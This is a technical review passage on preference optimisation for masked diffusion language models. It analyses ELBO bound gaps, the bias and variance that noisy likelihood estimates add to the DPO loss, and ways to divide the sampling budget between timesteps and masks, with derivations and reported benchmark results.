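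Jiang and colleagues computed the gap exactly in a small model that generates two tokens, each A or B, and starts with a gap of zero. They trained it for 1,500 steps with exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise. The gap grew substantially when they used the ELBO for all responses, and less, though still noticeably, with the method of Wang and colleagues. In both cases, adding a term that raises the ELBO of every sampled response, good or bad, limited the gap's growth.

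Jiang and colleagues then added this term to the training of LLaDA 8B Instruct. With responses of 256 tokens, accuracy on Countdown rose from 12.5% to 75.4% when the rest of the method used only ELBOs, and from 52.0% to 80.1% when it used the mixture. These effects are large but fragile. Adding the term to the mixture method lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 44.5% at 128 tokens, and from 70.3% to 55.5% at 512 tokens. They also warn that results can differ substantially between random seeds, and they used one fixed seed.

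The two papers report very different results with the plain ELBO. Jiang and colleagues got 12.5% on Countdown, below the untrained model's 16.8%, while Wang and colleagues averaged 67.1%. Both started from the same model, so other choices in the training procedure must matter a great deal, and it would be a mistake to attribute the 12.5% only to the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood.

In *GDSD*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue for dropping the likelihood. They name the bound gap as one source of bias in ELBO-based reinforcement learning and cite earlier work for the claim that such bias can make training collapse. Their method trains the model to match a teacher's predictions at masked positions. The teacher is an earlier copy of the model, adjusted toward high-reward responses. They report gains of up to 19.6 percentage points over earlier ELBO-based methods. Because the method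 changes the whole objective, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding the bound gap.

Only part of this carries over to DPO. Tang and colleagues are mainly concerned with ratios that correct for sampling from an older policy, and DPO on a fixed set of pairs has no such ratios. DPO also pushes a rejected response down less as the score of its pair rises, and LLaDA 1.5 trained for a single pass over the data at a very low learning rate. Both leave less room for the gap to grow. But the loss pushes down the ELBO of one response in every DPO pair, so the objection applies to every update.

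LLaDA 1.5 has a partial safeguard in the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which Zhu and colleagues added with a weight of 0.05 to make training more stable. Like the extra term of Jiang and colleagues, this loss raises ELBOs. But fine-tuning normally uses good responses, and a term that covers only those would not directly affect the gap for rejected responses.

### An alternative for preference data

In a student workshop paper, *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Shankar (2026) raises the problem for offline training, the setting of DPO. The difference between two ELBOs is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the difference between the log-likelihoods, so it is unclear what optimizing it achieves.

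Shankar's method, EMBR, requires a numerical reward for each response, not just a preference between responses. Its contrastive version relies on a property of the optimal policy: the difference in $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ between two responses equals their difference in reward divided by $\beta$. The loss is the squared deviation from this target. Another version computes an ELBO and an upper bound for each of the four likelihoods, finds the smallest and largest deviations these bounds allow, and minimizes the larger of their squares. This directly penalizes wide gaps between the bounds, since they widen the range of possible deviations. Shankar calls the result a strict upper bound, but it uses the formula of Wang and colleagues without the constant, so the guarantee can fail in the same way.

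| Offline method | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with ELBOs | 58.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 |
| EMBR, contrastive, ELBOs only | 63.1 | 36.4 | 35.0 |
| EMBR, contrastive, both bounds | 68.5 | 37.0 | 39.8 |

HumanEval is a set of programming problems. Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of the bounds, because DPO uses a different loss function from both and ignores the size of the rewards. Using both bounds improved all three scores, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. But the same paper lists the starting LLaDA model at 68.7% to 78.2% on GSM8K, depending on response length, and none of these offline runs beat even the low end of that range. Shankar also lists a VRPO score copied from Zhu and colleagues, who used different preference data, and notes that it isn't comparable.

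### Random masks and deployed decoding

So far, the log-likelihood has been based on the probability of a response under random-order unmasking. But deployed models usually reveal their most confident predictions first, often one block at a time from left to right, and this order changes the probability of the response.

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are the network's top choices in the original two-token predictions. A sampler that reveals the most confident position first will always start with $a$, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The probability of the text under this sampler is then 0.25, with a logarithm of −1.386. The ELBO of −1.263 exceeds this by 0.12, about sixteen times the bound gap, so it isn't a lower bound for this sampler.

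Tang and colleagues count this mismatch as the second source of bias in ELBO-based training. Wang and colleagues tried to correct it by making the masked copies look like the states that the sampler visits. They picked a random block, left the earlier blocks almost entirely visible, masked all the later ones and applied random masking only within the chosen block. With the mixture, this raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 69.9% on Countdown and from 36.9% to 38.4% on MATH500. With the upper bound alone, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 69.3% on Countdown and did not change on MATH500. On Countdown, the choice of masks mattered more than the choice of bound, since replacing the ELBO with the mixture had added only 2.8 points.

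DPO trains on a fixed dataset of responses, so the mismatch affects what the model learns but not which responses it learns from. LLaDA 1.5 masks positions anywhere in the response, so part of each update trains predictions that block-by-block decoding never makes, such as filling in an early word when the end of the answer is already visible. LLaDA 1.5 still beat its starting model under most of the decoding methods Zhu and colleagues tried. The block-diffusion ELBO of LLaDA2.0 removes the mismatch between blocks but still averages over random orders within each block.

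Developers can measure the remaining error on a small sample of pairs. Turok and colleagues' method computes the exact log-likelihood under a deterministic confidence rule, and averaging over many masked copies gives a precise estimate of the ELBO. Computing both quantities for the policy and the reference model after training would show whether the preference score has risen for the model as deployed or only for the average over random orders.

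## What sampling noise does to the loss and its gradient

A training step uses only a few masked copies of each response, so the estimated preference score $\hat s$ differs randomly from the true score $s$. The estimate is unbiased (its average over all maskings is $s$), but the loss computed from it is biased, and the gradient is noisy in two ways. On the project page for LLaDA 1.5, Zhu and colleagues call this the key challenge of applying DPO to masked diffusion models.

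### An unbiased score and a biased loss

The loss on one pair with score $s$ is $\ell(s) = -\log \sigma(s)$. In the earlier example, where a single draw gave a score of 3 or −1 around a true score of 1, the noise raised the expected loss from 0.31 to 0.68. This happens because the loss is convex, so the low score raises it more than the high score lowers it. The loss levels off near zero for high scores and grows almost linearly as the score falls.

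Zhu and colleagues illustrated this by drawing scores from Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and variances from 0.1 to 1. The bias and variance of the loss grew steadily with the variance of the score. At a variance of 1, the expected loss works out to 0.81, which is 0.11 too high.

Larger batches reduce the variance but not the bias. In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues split the variance of a batch's average loss into a part due to the choice of preference pairs, which every DPO run has, and a part due to the random masks. Both parts are inversely proportional to the number of pairs. But if masking noise raises the expected loss of every pair by 0.1, the expected batch average is also 0.1 too high, whether the batch has 64 pairs or 64,000.

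### Bounds on the error in the loss

Let $V$ be the score variance, the variance of $\hat s$ over random maskings of one fixed pair. The main theorem of Zhu and colleagues gives two bounds:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(\hat s) - \ell(s)\big| \le \sqrt{V}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big[\ell(\hat s)\big] \le 4V.$$

The proof starts from the slope of the loss, $-\sigma(-s)$, which always lies between −1 and 0. An error in the score therefore changes the loss by no more than its own size:

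$$|\ell(\hat s) - \ell(s)| \le |\hat s - s|.$$

Averaging both sides over the maskings turns the right-hand side into the mean absolute error of the score, which is at most the root-mean-square error, $\sqrt V$. This proves the first bound.

For the second, they split the distance between a loss and its mean into two pieces:

$$\ell(\hat s) - \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat s) = \big[\ell(\hat s) - \ell(s)\big] + \big[\ell(s) - \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat s)\big].$$

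Since $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$, the variance is at most twice the mean square of the first piece plus twice the mean square of the second. Each mean square is at most $V$, so the variance is at most $4V$.

The constant 4 can be 1. The mean squared distance of a random quantity from a fixed number is smallest when that number is its mean, and this smallest value is the variance. Measuring from $\ell(s)$ instead can only increase it:

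$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\ell(\hat s)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\hat s) - \ell(s))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat s - s)^2\big] = V.$$

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, used the same step for a related loss.

The first bound can also be improved. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a bound on the bias, but its left-hand side is the mean absolute error, which includes scatter that averages out over many draws. The bias proper is $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat s) - \ell(s)$. To bound it, note that the curvature of the loss is $\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)$, which is at most 1/4, so

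$$\ell(\hat s) \le \ell(s) + \ell'(s)(\hat s - s) + \tfrac{1}{8}(\hat s - s)^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero because the score is unbiased, and the last averages to $V/8$. Convexity rules out a negative bias, so

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat s) - \ell(s) \le \frac{V}{8}.$$

This bound is tighter than $\sqrt V$ whenever $V$ is below 64. The table compares the bounds with the actual errors for Gaussian noise with $V = 1$ around a true score of 0.

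| | Actual value | Published bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.40 | 1 | |
| Bias | 0.11 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Variance of the loss | 0.27 | 4 | 1 |

The $V/8$ bound is a special case of a result about smooth functions of an estimated average. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used that result in *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* to work out how many samples problems involving such functions need. With independent draws, $V$ is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so doubling the draws halves the $V/8$ bound, while halving $\sqrt V$ takes four times as many.

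### How loose the bounds are in practice

Zhu and colleagues measured a score variance of 2.2 and a loss variance of 0.0031 using four masked copies per ELBO and shared masks. Their theorem bounds the loss variance at 8.8, nearly 3,000 times the measured value.

Part of the difference arises because the proof uses the steepest possible slope of the loss, while the loss is much flatter for pairs the policy already ranks correctly. For small errors, the variance of the loss is about $\sigma(-s)^2\, V$, an approximation Zhu and colleagues also derive. At a true score of $s = 2$, this is $0.014V$, or 0.03 for the measured score variance.

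The comparison may also exaggerate the looseness. Zhu and colleagues processed 128 pairs in batches of 16 and do not make clear whether the loss variance is for single pairs or batch averages. If it is for averages, the variance for a single pair would be about 16 times higher, or 0.05, which is still far below 8.8.

Their measurements without shared masks favor this second reading. The score variance was 2,183.7 and the loss variance was 62.0. Gaussian noise with that score variance, centered on a score of 0, would give a single pair a loss variance of about 740. An average over 16 pairs would have a variance of about 47, which is much closer to the reported 62.0.

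The theorem shows that reducing noise in the score limits noise in the loss, but it doesn't accurately predict how noisy the loss will be.

### The gradient weight

The weight $\sigma(-\hat s)$ in the DPO update should drop as the policy learns a pair. At a true score of 2, for example, it should be 0.12.

When the policy and the reference use separate masks, the estimated score has a standard deviation of about 47, even with four masked copies per ELBO. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 47 too high or 47 too low, so a true score of 2 is estimated as 49 or −45. At 49, the weight is practically 0 and the pair contributes almost nothing to the update. At −45, it is practically 1, as if the policy ranked the pair badly wrong, so the average weight is about 0.5.

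Gaussian noise gives nearly the same result. The table shows the average weight without noise, with a standard deviation of 1.5 (from the score variance of 2.2 measured under shared masks), and with a standard deviation of 47.

| True score | No noise | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

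With the smaller amount of noise, training still concentrates on the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, but with the larger amount it treats all three pairs almost alike. At the larger amount, the average weight doesn't fall to 0.12 until the true score reaches about 55. With the $\beta$ of 0.2 used for LLaDA 1.5, the policy would have to improve the ELBO of the chosen response, relative to that of the rejected one, by 275 instead of the 10 needed without noise.

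So learned pairs keep pushing the policy further from the reference. This is close to the unweighted version of DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues warned could make a language model degenerate, although their experiments used autoregressive models with exact likelihoods.

The loss changes even more than the weight. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 47 raises the expected loss from 0.69 to about 18.7 at a true score of 0, and from 0.13 to about 17.7 at a true score of 2. Raising the true score from 0 to 2 still reduces the expected loss by about 1, but that is small compared with the roughly 18 that noise adds.

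### Why training can still make progress

With noise this large, the weight is below 0.02 or above 0.98 in about 93% of draws, so training behaves almost as if a coin flip decided whether to skip each pair or apply its update at full strength. This is wasteful, but the updates can still point in the right direction. If the weight were independent of the ELBO gradients, the average update at a true score of 2 would be 0.48 times the exact difference between those gradients, so only its size would be wrong.

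The weight is only partly independent of the policy's gradients. With separate masks, the noise from the reference is independent of these gradients, but the policy's own masked copies affect both the weight and the gradients. A more general argument covers this dependence. Hu and colleagues point out that the gradient computed from noisy estimates is the exact gradient of the noisy loss. Training is therefore ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the expected noisy loss $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat s)$ rather than on $\ell(s)$.

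For large Gaussian noise and a true score that is small by comparison, this expected loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat s) \approx 0.4\sqrt{V} - \frac{s}{2}.$$

The second term rewards a higher score, as intended, but the first rewards a lower score variance. The policy can therefore reduce its loss by making its log-probabilities vary less between maskings, even if it doesn't rank the pair any better. Lowering the standard deviation by 1 reduces the loss almost as much as raising the score by 1. It is unclear how much a real policy can reduce its loss this way, because much of the noise comes from the frozen reference, which training cannot change.

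Hu and colleagues also proved that this kind of training converges, but only up to an error that depends on the noise. For convex problems, the final loss exceeds the best possible one by at most a term that shrinks as the number of steps grows, plus a second term that does not. For the DPO loss, the second term would be the smaller of $V/4$ and $2\sqrt V$, where $V$ is the score variance. That is 0.55 for $V = 2.2$ and about 93 for $V = 2{,}183.7$. An untrained policy has a loss of only 0.69, so the guarantee is weak in the first case and useless in the second. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem either, and the corresponding result for nonconvex problems guarantees only a point where the gradient is small.

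### Two sources of noise in the gradient

The gradient of the estimated loss is $-\sigma(-\hat s)\,\nabla \hat s$, so noise enters through the weight $\sigma(-\hat s)$ and through the score gradient $\nabla \hat s$, which contains the ELBO gradients. Let $V_\nabla$ be the variance of $\nabla \hat s$, summed over all the parameters, and suppose that the length of $\nabla \hat s$ never exceeds a constant $C$. Then

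$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla \ell(\hat s) - \nabla \ell(s)\big\| \le \frac{C}{4}\sqrt{V} + \sqrt{V_\nabla}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big[\nabla \ell(\hat s)\big] \le \frac{C^2}{8} V + 2V_\nabla,$$

where the variance on the right is again a sum over all the parameters.

To prove this, write the error, apart from its sign, as

$$\sigma(-\hat s)\nabla \hat s - \sigma(-s)\nabla s = \big[\sigma(-\hat s) - \sigma(-s)\big]\nabla \hat s + \sigma(-s)\big[\nabla \hat s - \nabla s\big].$$

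The first term is the error from a wrong weight. Its norm is at most $\frac{C}{4}|\hat s - s|$ because the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4. The second term is the error from noisy ELBO gradients, and its norm is at most $\|\nabla \hat s - \nabla s\|$ because the weight is below 1. Averaging the sum of these norms gives the first bound. Averaging the squared error and using $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$ again gives the second bound.

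Zhu and colleagues state the variance bound with $V_\nabla$ in place of $2V_\nabla$, but their proof doesn't justify the smaller constant because it adds up the squares of several pieces of the error and omits the cross terms. Both kinds of noise matter with either constant.

Measurements by Zhu and colleagues show that score variance alone isn't enough to predict the noise in the gradient. With shared masks, cutting the number of masked copies from four to one raised the gradient variance from 2.5 to 13.0. Keeping four copies but using separate masks raised it only to 10.6, although the score variance was about fifty times higher than with one copy and shared masks (2,183.7 against 44.0). The researchers measured the gradient in a single layer because storing full gradients would have taken too much memory, so the exact ratios may differ in other layers.

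The bounds explain this pattern. The weight always lies between 0 and 1, so once it flips between these extremes, more score noise can hardly make it noisier. The noise in the ELBO gradients has no such limit. It depends only on the policy's masked copies, because the reference has no gradient, so sharing masks with the reference doesn't reduce it.

Jindal and colleagues found the same two sources in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labeled good or bad. But in KTO the weight is proportional to the slope of the sigmoid, which is close to zero when the score is very high or very low. At a true score of 0, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 47 would reduce the average slope from 0.25 to less than 0.01. Noise that makes DPO's weight flip between 0 and 1 would therefore almost stop KTO from learning.

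Jindal and colleagues subtract the batch average from each score to keep the scores where the sigmoid is steep. This raised their model's win rate against LLaDA 8B Instruct by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points in three settings. Noise reduction can explain little of that gain, because subtracting the average in their batches of eight lowers the variance by only an eighth when the masks are independent.

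### The published loss curves

Zhu and colleagues plotted the smoothed training loss over the first 500 steps, roughly a tenth of a full run. The plot covers losses from about 0.4 to 1.0 with shared masks and from about 10 to 70 without them.

These ranges fit the calculation above. With shared masks, every estimated score is exactly zero at the first step, because the policy and the reference are still identical and see the same masked copies. The loss therefore starts at 0.69 and becomes noisy only as the policy moves away from the reference. With separate masks, the loss is noisy from the first step. The expected loss at a true score of 0 is then about 18.7 with four masked copies per ELBO, and would be about 37 with one if the standard deviation doubles.

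Zhu and colleagues report that their variance reduction made the loss curves smoother and the loss fall faster and end lower. The smoother curves are direct evidence of less noise. The lower loss is harder to interpret, because less noise reduces the expected loss even if the policy doesn't change. A policy with a plotted loss of 20 may rank its preference pairs as well as one with a loss of 0.6. A fair comparison would evaluate both policies with the same precise estimator.

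### Causes other than variance

Zhu and colleagues attribute the instability of preference training mainly to noisy likelihood estimates, but acknowledge that other factors may contribute, such as a mismatch between human preference data and the denoising process on which the model was trained. They leave this for future work.

Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that variance isn't the only problem. Tang and colleagues attribute training collapse to the bias of the ELBO, and they note that reinforcement learning with ELBOs remains effective with as few as four masked copies.

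An estimate with no sampling noise can still be wrong. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) addresses a bias that arises when a method scores all the masked tokens independently. It splits the response into groups, masks one group at a time and adds up the log-probabilities. For the two-token response $(a, b)$ with the original predictions, one group containing both tokens gives log 0.5 + log 0.4 = −1.609, and two groups of one token each give log 0.8 + log 0.5 = −0.916. Neither estimate is random, but the first is below the log-likelihood of −1.255 and the second is above it.

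## Dividing the sampling budget between timesteps and masks

A budget of eight masked copies per ELBO estimate can mean eight timesteps with one copy each, one timestep with eight copies, or something in between. Each option takes eight passes through the network and gives the right ELBO on average. Zhu and colleagues proved that one copy per timestep gives the lowest variance, and they trained LLaDA 1.5 that way.

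### The variance of an ELBO estimate

Let $z$ be the ELBO estimate from a single masked copy. It depends on the timestep $t$ and on which tokens the draw happens to mask. At a given timestep, let $g(t)$ be the mean of $z$ over all possible masks and $v(t)$ its variance. The law of total variance splits the variance of $z$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[z] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[g(t)\big]}_{V_t} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[v(t)\big]}_{V_{\mathrm{mask}}}.$$

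The first part, $V_t$, measures how much the average result changes between timesteps. The second, $V_{\mathrm{mask}}$, measures how much results differ at the same timestep because the draws mask different tokens. The fixed-count estimator uses the number of masked tokens in place of the timestep.

Averaging $n_{\mathrm{mask}}$ copies at one timestep leaves the mean at $g(t)$ and divides the variance around it by $n_{\mathrm{mask}}$. The variance of this average is therefore $V_t + V_{\mathrm{mask}}/n_{\mathrm{mask}}$. Averaging over $n_t$ independent timesteps divides the whole expression by $n_t$:

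$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat B\big] = \frac{V_t}{n_t} + \frac{V_{\mathrm{mask}}}{n_t\, n_{\mathrm{mask}}}.$$

The denominator of the second term is the total budget $n$, so only the first term depends on how a developer divides it. The first term is smallest when $n_t = n$ and $n_{\mathrm{mask}} = 1$. Extra masked copies at a single timestep all share that timestep's error, so even infinitely many would leave a variance of $V_t$.

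The printed proof has stray minus signs in its intermediate lines, but the final formula is correct. The same formula holds for the gradient of the ELBO estimate, with its own $V_t$ and $V_{\mathrm{mask}}$. It also holds for the preference score with shared masks if $z$ is the difference between policy and reference on one masked copy.

In the two-token example, the fixed-count estimator masks one or two tokens with equal probability. The average result is −0.916 with one masked token and −1.609 with two, which gives $V_t = 0.120$. With two masked tokens there is only one possible mask and no further variance. With one, the result is −0.446 or −1.386, a variance of 0.221. Half of the draws are of this kind, so $V_{\mathrm{mask}} = 0.110$. A budget of four copies then gives these variances:

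| Timesteps × copies per timestep | Variance of the ELBO estimate |
|---|---|
| 4 × 1 | 0.058 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.088 |
| 1 × 4 | 0.148 |

The result depends on timesteps being free to draw. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) studies a setting where the corresponding step is expensive. There, an image diffusion model guides the training of another model, such as a 3D scene, and each estimate starts by rendering and encoding an image. Let $c_{\mathrm{render}}$ be the cost of that step and $c_{\mathrm{denoise}}$ the cost of one pass through the diffusion model. The best number of noise draws per image is

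$$K^\star = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_W^2\, c_{\mathrm{render}}}{\sigma_A^2\, c_{\mathrm{denoise}}}},$$

where $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance between noise draws for one image and $\sigma_A^2$ the variance between images. Reusing an image pays if rendering is expensive enough. For a language model, drawing another timestep only means drawing another number, so the cost in the numerator is practically zero and one copy per timestep is best.

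### Measured variances

Zhu and colleagues measured the variance of the preference score for five ways of dividing the budget, all with shared masks. For each of 128 preference pairs, they computed the score eight times with new random draws each time, using a checkpoint from VRPO training as the policy. They also measured the variance of the gradient, but only for a single layer.

The table also shows what the formula predicts for the score when fitted to the 1 × 4 and 2 × 2 results.

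| Timesteps × copies | Score variance | Predicted | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 44.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| 1 × 4 | 7.3 | (fitted) | 4.7 |
| 2 × 2 | 4.7 | (fitted) | 2.5 |
| 4 × 1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 8 × 1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The fit solves two equations from the formula: $V_t + V_{\mathrm{mask}}/4 = 7.3$ for 1 × 4 and $V_t/2 + V_{\mathrm{mask}}/4 = 4.7$ for 2 × 2. Subtracting the second from the first gives $V_t/2 = 2.6$, so $V_t = 5.2$ and $V_{\mathrm{mask}} = 8.4$.

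The measured order agrees with the theory. With four copies, the score variance falls as the number of timesteps rises, and 4 × 1 and 8 × 1 have somewhat lower variance than predicted. But the 1 × 1 variance is more than three times the prediction, and no other choice of $V_t$ and $V_{\mathrm{mask}}$ would remove the mismatch, because going from one timestep to four, with one copy each, should divide the variance by exactly four. It should therefore fall from 44.0 to 11.0, but the measured value is 2.2.

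Zhu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy or say whether all five measurements used the same checkpoint. Different checkpoints could have caused it, since a policy further from the reference would have a higher score variance. Rare draws are another possible cause. If a draw masks only one token of a 500-token response, the estimator multiplies the difference between policy and reference on that token by 500, and a few such draws can dominate a variance computed from eight repeats. The gradient variance for 1 × 1 is closer to the theory, at 13.0 compared with the 10 predicted from the 4 × 1 result.

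A budget of eight should therefore cut the score variance about eightfold compared with a single copy. The measured drop from 44.0 to 1.0 probably doesn't reliably predict what other developers would see.

### Variances at fixed timesteps

For the conference version, Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement with the timestep fixed at one of four values, using the same value for the chosen and the rejected response.

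| Timestep | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score variance | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Gradient variance | 16.4 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

They point out that the score variance differs only about twofold between timesteps, which is small compared with the total reduction from VRPO. They conclude that the gains come from dividing the budget well and sharing masks rather than from picking particular timesteps.

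The experiment supports only part of this. Fixing the timestep removes $V_t$, so the table shows how much noise mask sampling adds at each timestep, but not how much the average result changes between timesteps, which is what makes additional timesteps useful.

The figures give a second estimate of the split, although Zhu and colleagues don't specify how many copies they used at each fixed timestep. They probably used one, because the gradient variances average 10.6, and with four copies the masks alone would contribute far more than the total variance of 2.5 measured for 4 × 1.

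On that reading, $V_{\mathrm{mask}}$ for the score is about 0.8, the average of the four values, and the 1 × 4 result implies that $V_t$ is about 7.1. These values predict 3.8 for 2 × 2, 2.0 for 4 × 1 and 1.0 for 8 × 1, which are closer overall to the measurements than the first fit's predictions. The timestep would then cause about 90% of the score variance, compared with 38% in the first fit. The true share remains uncertain because four timesteps are a small sample and exclude those near zero, where masks can be noisiest.

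The masks seem to contribute more to the gradient variance than the timestep does. With the timestep fixed, the variance averages 10.6, which is most of the 13.0 measured for 1 × 1. This would explain why 2 × 2 and 4 × 1 have the same gradient variance even though their score variances differ by a factor of two. Additional timesteps make the weight on each pair more accurate, but they may do little to improve the direction of the update.

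### Spreading the timesteps evenly

Zhu and colleagues describe $V_t$ and $V_{\mathrm{mask}}$ as properties of the data and the forward process that cannot be reduced. This is true if all the draws are independent, but the errors of dependent draws can partly cancel without extra passes. Zhu and colleagues tested only independent timesteps with DPO, and experiments with the methods below used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

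The simplest method is stratified sampling. With a budget of eight, it divides the interval from 0 to 1 into eight equal parts and draws one timestep from each. The estimate remains unbiased, and the timesteps cannot all land near the same value. In the two-token example with four copies, stratified sampling masks one token in two copies and both tokens in the other two. This removes $V_t$ and lowers the variance from 0.058 to 0.028.

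The benefit for DPO depends on how much of the variance comes from timesteps and how much from masks, which is uncertain. If $g(t)$ changes linearly with $t$, dividing the timestep range into eight equal parts reduces the timestep's contribution by a factor of 64. At a budget of eight, the score variance would then drop from 1.7 to 1.1 under the first estimate of the split, and from 1.0 to about 0.1 under the second.

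In *Bringing Stability to Diffusion*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested stratified sampling while fine-tuning LLaDA 8B Instruct. They spread the timesteps over the examples in a batch rather than over several copies of one response. Accuracy on GSM8K was 55.6%, compared with 50.6% to 53.7% in three runs of standard training. On two other datasets, accuracy was within the range of the standard runs. They trained with stratified sampling only once per dataset, so this is weak evidence of a benefit.

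They had more success with two other methods. The first draws some timesteps more often than others and divides each result by the probability density of its timestep, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The density that minimizes the variance is proportional to $\sqrt{g(t)^2 + v(t)}$, where the mean $g(t)$ and variance $v(t)$ are now taken over examples as well as masks. Jia and colleagues fitted this curve once before training, from 15 examples with 70 timesteps each and 15 masked copies per timestep.

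The second method, MIRROR, makes two masked copies at the same timestep. It draws a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token, then masks the token in the first copy if $U_i < t$ and in the second if $U_i > 1 - t$. Below $t = 0.5$, no token is masked in both copies, so if the hard tokens are masked in one, the easy ones tend to be masked in the other. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. HiTab is a set of questions about tables, and OpenScience covers several academic subjects.

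| Fine-tuning method | OpenScience | GSM8K | HiTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.5 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| MIRROR | 46.4 | 53.7 | 64.5 |
| Fitted timesteps | 46.8 | 58.6 | 61.4 |
| Both | 52.5 | 60.5 | 67.1 |

MIRROR doubles the number of passes, so part of its gain may come from the extra compute. It also places two copies at one timestep, contrary to the allocation result. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two copies' results at that timestep. The variance is $V_t + V_{\mathrm{mask}}(1+\rho)/2$ for a mirrored pair and $(V_t + V_{\mathrm{mask}})/2$ for two independent timesteps, so the mirrored pair is better only if $-\rho V_{\mathrm{mask}} > V_t$. If $V_t$ is 7.1 and $V_{\mathrm{mask}}$ is 0.8, the mirrored pair cannot be better for the preference score, even with a perfect negative correlation. It could still be better for the gradient, where the masks seem to cause most of the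 variance.

Fitting the timesteps would require a new curve for DPO. Jia and colleagues' curve minimizes the variance of the ordinary training loss, but with shared masks the relevant quantity is the difference between the policy and the reference. That difference is zero at the start of training and changes as the policy learns, so a curve fitted beforehand would not help.

### Fixed timesteps in GDPO

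Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, went further and removed the randomness of the timesteps. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Their method, GDPO, is a reinforcement learning method and not a form of DPO, despite the similar name.

They applied the same variance split to 1,000 texts and found that most of the variance of an ELBO estimate came from the random timestep. When they plotted the average loss against the timestep, the curve was smooth and had a similar shape for many texts. The ELBO is the integral of $g(t)$ from 0 to 1, and numerical integration works well on smooth curves. They therefore evaluated the curve at $N$ fixed timesteps, with one random masked copy at each, and took a weighted sum:

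$$\hat B = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, z(t_j, \tilde y_j).$$

The timesteps and weights come from Gaussian quadrature, a standard integration rule. The usual three-point version on the interval from 0 to 1 uses timesteps 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, with weights 0.278, 0.444 and 0.278. It is exact if $g(t)$ is a polynomial of degree five or less. In the two-token example, masking each token with probability $t$ gives $g(t) = -0.916 - 0.693t$, a straight line, so a single point at $t = 0.5$ gives the correct mean of −1.263.

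For other curves, fixed timesteps introduce a bias that more masked copies at the same timesteps cannot remove. Rojas and colleagues proved that for smooth curves this bias shrinks quickly as $N$ grows. They also derived a faster rate for the variance, $1/N^2$ instead of $1/N$, but the derivation assumes that the network's log-probabilities vary less when the user chooses more integration points, which is implausible.

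The measurements are more convincing than this part of the theory. Rojas and colleagues estimated the ELBO of each of 1,000 texts 16 times and compared the results with an average over 1,024 random draws. Quadrature had lower error and variance than random timesteps for the same number of passes, and two or three points gave most of the benefit.

They then trained models on Countdown, changing only the estimator. Three fixed timesteps beat random timesteps even when the random version used more passes. In a separate comparison, going from two points to three raised Countdown accuracy from 48.8% to 64.5% for responses of 128 tokens and from 77.3% to 80.9% for 512 tokens. On GSM8K the same change made almost no difference.

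GDPO's estimator would fit into the DPO loss without other changes. If the policy and the reference used the same timesteps, the integration error would depend only on the difference between their loss curves, which is small while the two models are close. But Rojas and colleagues measured a single model's loss curve, and nobody has shown that the difference between the policy's and the reference's curves is equally smooth.

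### Complementary masks

*DiffuCoder* (2025) introduced coupled-GRPO to reduce the noise from sampling both timesteps and masks in the reinforcement learning of a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model for code. The method draws timesteps in pairs that add up to the maximum, so on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.3 is paired with 0.7. According to the project's code repository, *ml diffucoder*, the two copies of the response in each pair have complementary masks. Every token is masked in exactly one copy, so two passes give a prediction for the whole response.

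Pairing timesteps $t$ and $1-t$ reduces $V_t$. If $g$ is linear, the average of $g(t)$ and $g(1-t)$ is the same for every $t$, so the timestep noise cancels completely. Covering every token once can also reduce $V_{\mathrm{mask}}$, because a pair cannot leave out all the hard tokens. MIRROR covers every token only when $t$ is at least 0.5, and it does not reduce $V_t$ because its two copies share a timestep.

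*DiffuCoder* reports a gain of 4.4% on EvalPlus, a set of programming tests, from training with coupled-GRPO. That gain reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the masks contributed. Rojas and colleagues compared GDPO with their own implementation of coupled-GRPO, and GDPO scored 9 to 23 percentage points higher on Countdown and slightly higher on Sudoku. But coupled-GRPO works with the probabilities of single tokens and GDPO with those of whole responses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling schemes either.

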